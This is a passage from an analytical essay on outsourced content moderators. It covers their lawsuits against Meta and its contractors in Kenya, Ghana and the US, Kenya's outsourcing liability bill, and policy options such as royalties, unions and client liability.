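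In March 2023, 43 moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel over the end of Sama's moderation work. They say they lost their jobs for organizing a union and that Majorel then refused to consider hiring them, according to Nairobi News' *43 sacked Facebook moderators sue Meta in Kenya*. They also allege that Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama. Meta argued that a Kenyan labor court had no power over a foreign company and that it hadn't employed the moderators. In April the judge ruled that the court could hear the case and left in place an order suspending the layoffs, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*.

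That early success may have brought the moderators little money. The court also ordered that salaries continue during the case, but Sama and Meta disobeyed, according to a speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa*. Settlement talks stalled in October 2023.

By September 2024 the group had grown to 187, and Kenya's Court of Appeal agreed that they could sue Meta. TechCabal's *Meta's ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* takes this to mean that Meta can be held liable, but the ruling let the case go ahead without deciding whether Meta was the moderators' employer or had harmed them. The $1.6 billion they seek comes to about $8.6 million each, nearly 14 times the 80 million shillings in News Central's report, so the two figures presumably cover different claims.

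Foxglove, which supports the moderators, thinks a ruling that Meta was their true employer could disrupt outsourced moderation around the world, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya legal battles against Meta are uniting content moderators across borders*. Courts in other countries wouldn't have to follow a Kenyan judgment, so its effect abroad would depend on how far it persuaded them or frightened companies into changing their contracts.

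Another 30 former workers have sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each (about $930,000), according to *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026). Their case covers both moderating Meta's platforms and labeling footage from its glasses to train AI. They describe seeing violence, nudity and child sexual exploitation, and one of them accuses the companies of intimidation and of dismissing people who wouldn't conform. It may matter little to a trauma claim whether a label was used to remove a post or train a model, because the worker had to watch the footage either way. It would matter much more to a claim for a share of the model's value, but these workers are reportedly suing over trauma and exploitation.

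Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that over 100 former workers were still seeking accountability by November 2026, more than four years after Motaung sued. According to Ngugi, the Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, was calling for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

A different Kenyan case shows why the location of moderators can also matter to users. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan legal group, the Katiba Institute, accuse Meta of amplifying hateful posts during the war in Tigray. The father of one of the Ethiopians, a professor, was murdered after a viral post accused him of links with rebels. Meta argued that its terms of service require such disputes to go to an American court. The High Court in Nairobi refused to dismiss the case because Facebook had a content review center in the city when the case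 was filed in December 2022, according to Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*. Sama stopped reviewing content there three months later. If having moderators in a country makes a platform easier to sue there, the platform has another reason to move them or do without them.

### Kenya's bill on outsourcing

Two months after the Court of Appeal's ruling, a leading Kenyan senator, Aaron Cheruiyot, introduced a bill that would change who is responsible for such claims. Under the text in Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), an outsourcing firm "shall be responsible for any claim raised by an employee" about the employment contract. The firm could not defend itself by saying that another company benefited from the work.

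Supporters say this gives workers someone to sue. Kimani Ichung'wah, the National Assembly majority leader, argued that the old employment law was written for people with physical workplaces and that the bill would recognize remote and outsourced workers as employees, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Cheruiyot described the bill as a set of changes that industry had requested to make Kenya more attractive to investors, Kenyans.co.ke reported. One commercial lawyer, however, worried that strict liability would scare outsourcing firms away, according to TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims*.

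Moderators and data labelers publicly opposed the bill in August 2025 (Nation, *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits*). Tech workers then challenged it in the High Court, arguing that the Senate had passed it unconstitutionally after heavy lobbying by technology companies and their contractors (Nderi, 2025, *Kenya*). In July 2026, leaders of gig workers' groups asked the government to amend the three clauses on employment and workplace safety, saying they shield multinational companies (Kipruto, 2026, *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*).

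Parliament approved the changes in August 2026. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) concludes that the changes effectively free Meta, and any other company that outsources work to Kenya, from liability. It also reports that President William Ruto told Sama's representatives in December 2024 that the law had changed and nobody could take them to court any longer. But the bill does nearly the opposite for Sama, leaving it open to lawsuits.

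The bill's original wording is somewhat narrower than its critics fear. It makes the outsourcing firm responsible but doesn't explicitly bar workers from also suing the client. It covers claims about the employment contract, so a claim that Meta itself violated a worker's constitutional rights might still be allowed. It also has no clause about cases already under way. But a judge could easily read it as requiring workers to sue the outsourcing firm instead of the client, and Meta's lawyers would certainly argue for that reading. Mzalendo, which tracks bills in Kenya's parliament, lists no presidential assent, though it also omits the August vote.

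### Ghana and the United States

In Ghana, moderators who worked on Meta's platforms for Majorel, now part of Teleperformance, complain of cramped housing and exposure to content showing murder, extreme violence and abuse. Du and Okolo report that Meta faces lawsuits there. Teleperformance says it provides a wellbeing program and pays well above the minimum wage. Psychological support could reduce the harm, but it wouldn't settle whether workers understood the risks when they took the job, or whether Meta shares responsibility for them.

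Facebook's $52 million settlement in 2020 is still the main US example of a platform paying outsourced moderators for psychological harm. Divided equally among more than 11,000 people, it would come to less than $4,800 each before legal fees. YouTube reached a smaller settlement of about $4.3 million with its moderators in 2022. Both platforms paid even though the moderators were hired through contractors, but neither case reached a final judgment, so the settlements don't establish that platforms are legally responsible for contractors' employees. DW describes a Kenyan case that followed Facebook's settlement as the first known challenge of its kind against the company outside the US.

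The American payments were for injuries, not for training data. Such a claim would require an illness, however many posts the moderator had labeled, and might be strong even if the illness began in the first week.

### Eight ways to share the gains

Some proposals to help moderators would put a price on labels, while others address harm, secrecy or weak bargaining power. The table compares the proposals, assuming a government or company carried them out.

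| Proposal | Who could benefit | Is it necessary to trace value to a person? | Could a company avoid it by moving the work? | Does it help after the job ends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell moderators that their decisions train models | Paid and volunteer moderators | No | It costs too little to be worth avoiding | Slightly, as evidence |
| Extra pay per label | People whose labels a company still buys | No, a count is enough | Yes | No |
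| Royalties | Anyone whose past labels are still in use | Yes, unless a fund pays everyone by the same formula | Not for labels it already has | Yes |
| Union agreement | Workers whom a recognized union covers | No | Yes | If it includes severance |
| Data cooperative | People who control their own data | Only to divide the money | Buyers could use other data | While the data still sells |
| Liability for client companies | Outsourced workers with a legal claim | No | Yes, unless the law covers work abroad | Yes |
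| Access to one's own data | People whom a data protection law covers | No | Sometimes | Yes, as evidence |
| Withholding work | Current workers and active volunteers | No | Yes | No |

### Disclosure and access to records

Telling moderators how a company uses their decisions is the easiest of these proposals to carry out. Du and Okolo want countries to require transparency about the work, and want companies to tell workers more about their assignments. A platform that considers the details of its training data a trade secret could still tell moderators "we use your decisions to train and test our models", which reveals very little.

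An outsourcing firm may not know what happens to the labels, so for outsourced moderators the duty would have to fall on the platform, or require the platform to inform the firm. Disclosure would also be more useful before someone accepts the job than on their last day.

Access to personal data can help people who have already left, as it did the workers who recovered their contracts under EU law. A former moderator might also request records of how many violent videos they reviewed and how quickly. These records could support a claim for injury or unpaid overtime, and would be better evidence than memory after several years. However, the right to see personal data doesn't include a right to be paid for it, and it may not cover a moderator's labels.

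### Pay per label and royalties

Extra pay per label is simple to calculate because outsourcing firms already count decisions, but it would stop as soon as the company no longer needed human labels. It would also make human review slightly more expensive. In the comparison by Levi and colleagues, a 10-cent payment per label would widen the cost gap between a person and a model from 63 to 73 cents per video. A company that could automate the decision would probably do so anyway. The extra cost is more likely to matter in languages that the model handles badly, where the company might move the work or review fewer videos.

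Royalties would be better for people who have lost their jobs, since the company would be paying them for labels it still uses. Karya, an Indian data labeling platform that Du and Okolo present as an ethical alternative, already promises workers royalties when it resells a dataset they contributed to. This is feasible because each sale has a date, a price and a list of contributors. Platforms usually keep their moderators' labels and train several generations of models on them, so there may never be any sale proceeds to share.

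A royalty fund would remove the need to trace each label. Suppose a platform saves $1 billion a year through automation and has to pay 5% of this into a fund for 100,000 current and former moderators. The fund would receive $50 million a year, or $500 per person. It could divide the money by hours worked instead of by number of labels, so moderators would be paid for the extra time that difficult cases take.

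The 5% in this example is arbitrary, and there isn't enough evidence to calculate a better figure. Supporters could reply that many fair payments, including the minimum wage, aren't based on measuring each person's contribution either. That is true, but then the fund is a tax on automation to benefit displaced workers, and its supporters would have to explain why it should go to moderators but not to laid-off translators.

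Sharing the gains with volunteers would also be difficult. If a fund paid Reddit's moderators the American freelance rate for their hours, each would receive an average of $158 a year. Some might resent even a larger sum if it came with instructions about how to run their communities.

### Unions, cooperatives and strikes

Unions can negotiate slower targets, a warning before automation and severance pay, which no formula for labels covers. Companies may try to stop them. Besides the claims in London and Nairobi, moderators in Turkey allege that a TikTok contractor fired them for trying to unionize, according to Du and Okolo. A court would have to decide whether each allegation is true, but fear of dismissal can weaken a union even if an employer has done nothing wrong.

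In June 2026, a Kenyan court ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace, according to Omelo and Nyarianya in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. This could raise the pay of outsourced workers in a factory where they work alongside permanent staff. It may do less for moderators in an outsourcing firm's own building, where there may be no agreement with the platform for them to benefit from.

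A union agreement helps laid-off workers only if the union negotiated it before the layoff or still has enough power to insist on one. The package in Barcelona came from such negotiations, and FIST's lawsuit suggests that some workers would rather have had their jobs back.

A data cooperative would pool its members' data and negotiate with buyers as a group. Commercial moderators could hardly start one, because their employers own the labels and keep them on company servers. Reddit's volunteers are better placed to start one, since some teams have already given researchers their private logs. A cooperative might license such logs to developers if Reddit's terms allowed it. But the logs of a few dozen small communities may not be worth much, and the users who wrote the posts could reasonably ask for a share of the money.

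Strikes put pressure on a platform as long as posts still need human review, even if nobody can say what a label is worth. If moderators handle 10% of reports and all of them walk out, the platform has to leave those reports waiting or let software decide. It can probably wait much longer if automation has cut the moderators' share to 1%. The Berlin workers went on strike before they had left their jobs, when they could still disrupt moderation.

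The June 2023 protest on Reddit shows how much volunteer moderators can achieve by withholding their work. Thousands of communities closed to the public after the company announced charges for outside software to access its data. Reddit wanted AI companies to pay for its archive, but the charges also threatened apps that many moderators used. The company exempted some moderation tools and accessibility apps, kept the charges, and warned moderators that it could replace those who kept their communities closed. Most communities reopened. The closures kept visitors away for a while, but Reddit still had the old posts it wanted AI companies to pay for.

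### Making client companies liable

Liability would give platforms a reason to prevent harm. Suppose reducing each moderator's exposure to graphic material costs $1,000 a year and prevents $2,000 worth of illness. A platform that never pays for the illness saves money by choosing a contractor that skips the precaution. If the platform has to pay for the illness, taking the precaution is cheaper.

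Du and Okolo criticize the current approach of bringing one lawsuit or investigation at a time. They want international bodies to clarify who is responsible for outsourced workers, and governments to protect collective bargaining and require mental health support. Joint liability would probably be the most useful rule for legal claims. It would let a worker recover the full amount from either the outsourcing firm or its client, and leave the two companies to divide the cost. Kenya's bill makes outsourcing firms answer for their employees, but it could also have stated explicitly that clients remain liable.

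A client that is liable in only one country can move the work to another. After moderators in Nairobi sued, a contractor in Accra was moderating for Meta, and moderators there now have similar complaints. The move shows how little a platform depends on any one city, though it doesn't prove that Meta was avoiding Kenyan courts. A law in the platform's home country that covered its contractors everywhere would be harder to avoid. It would also make human moderation more expensive, which could speed up automation and eliminate some moderators' jobs, though moderators already injured by the work could still sue.
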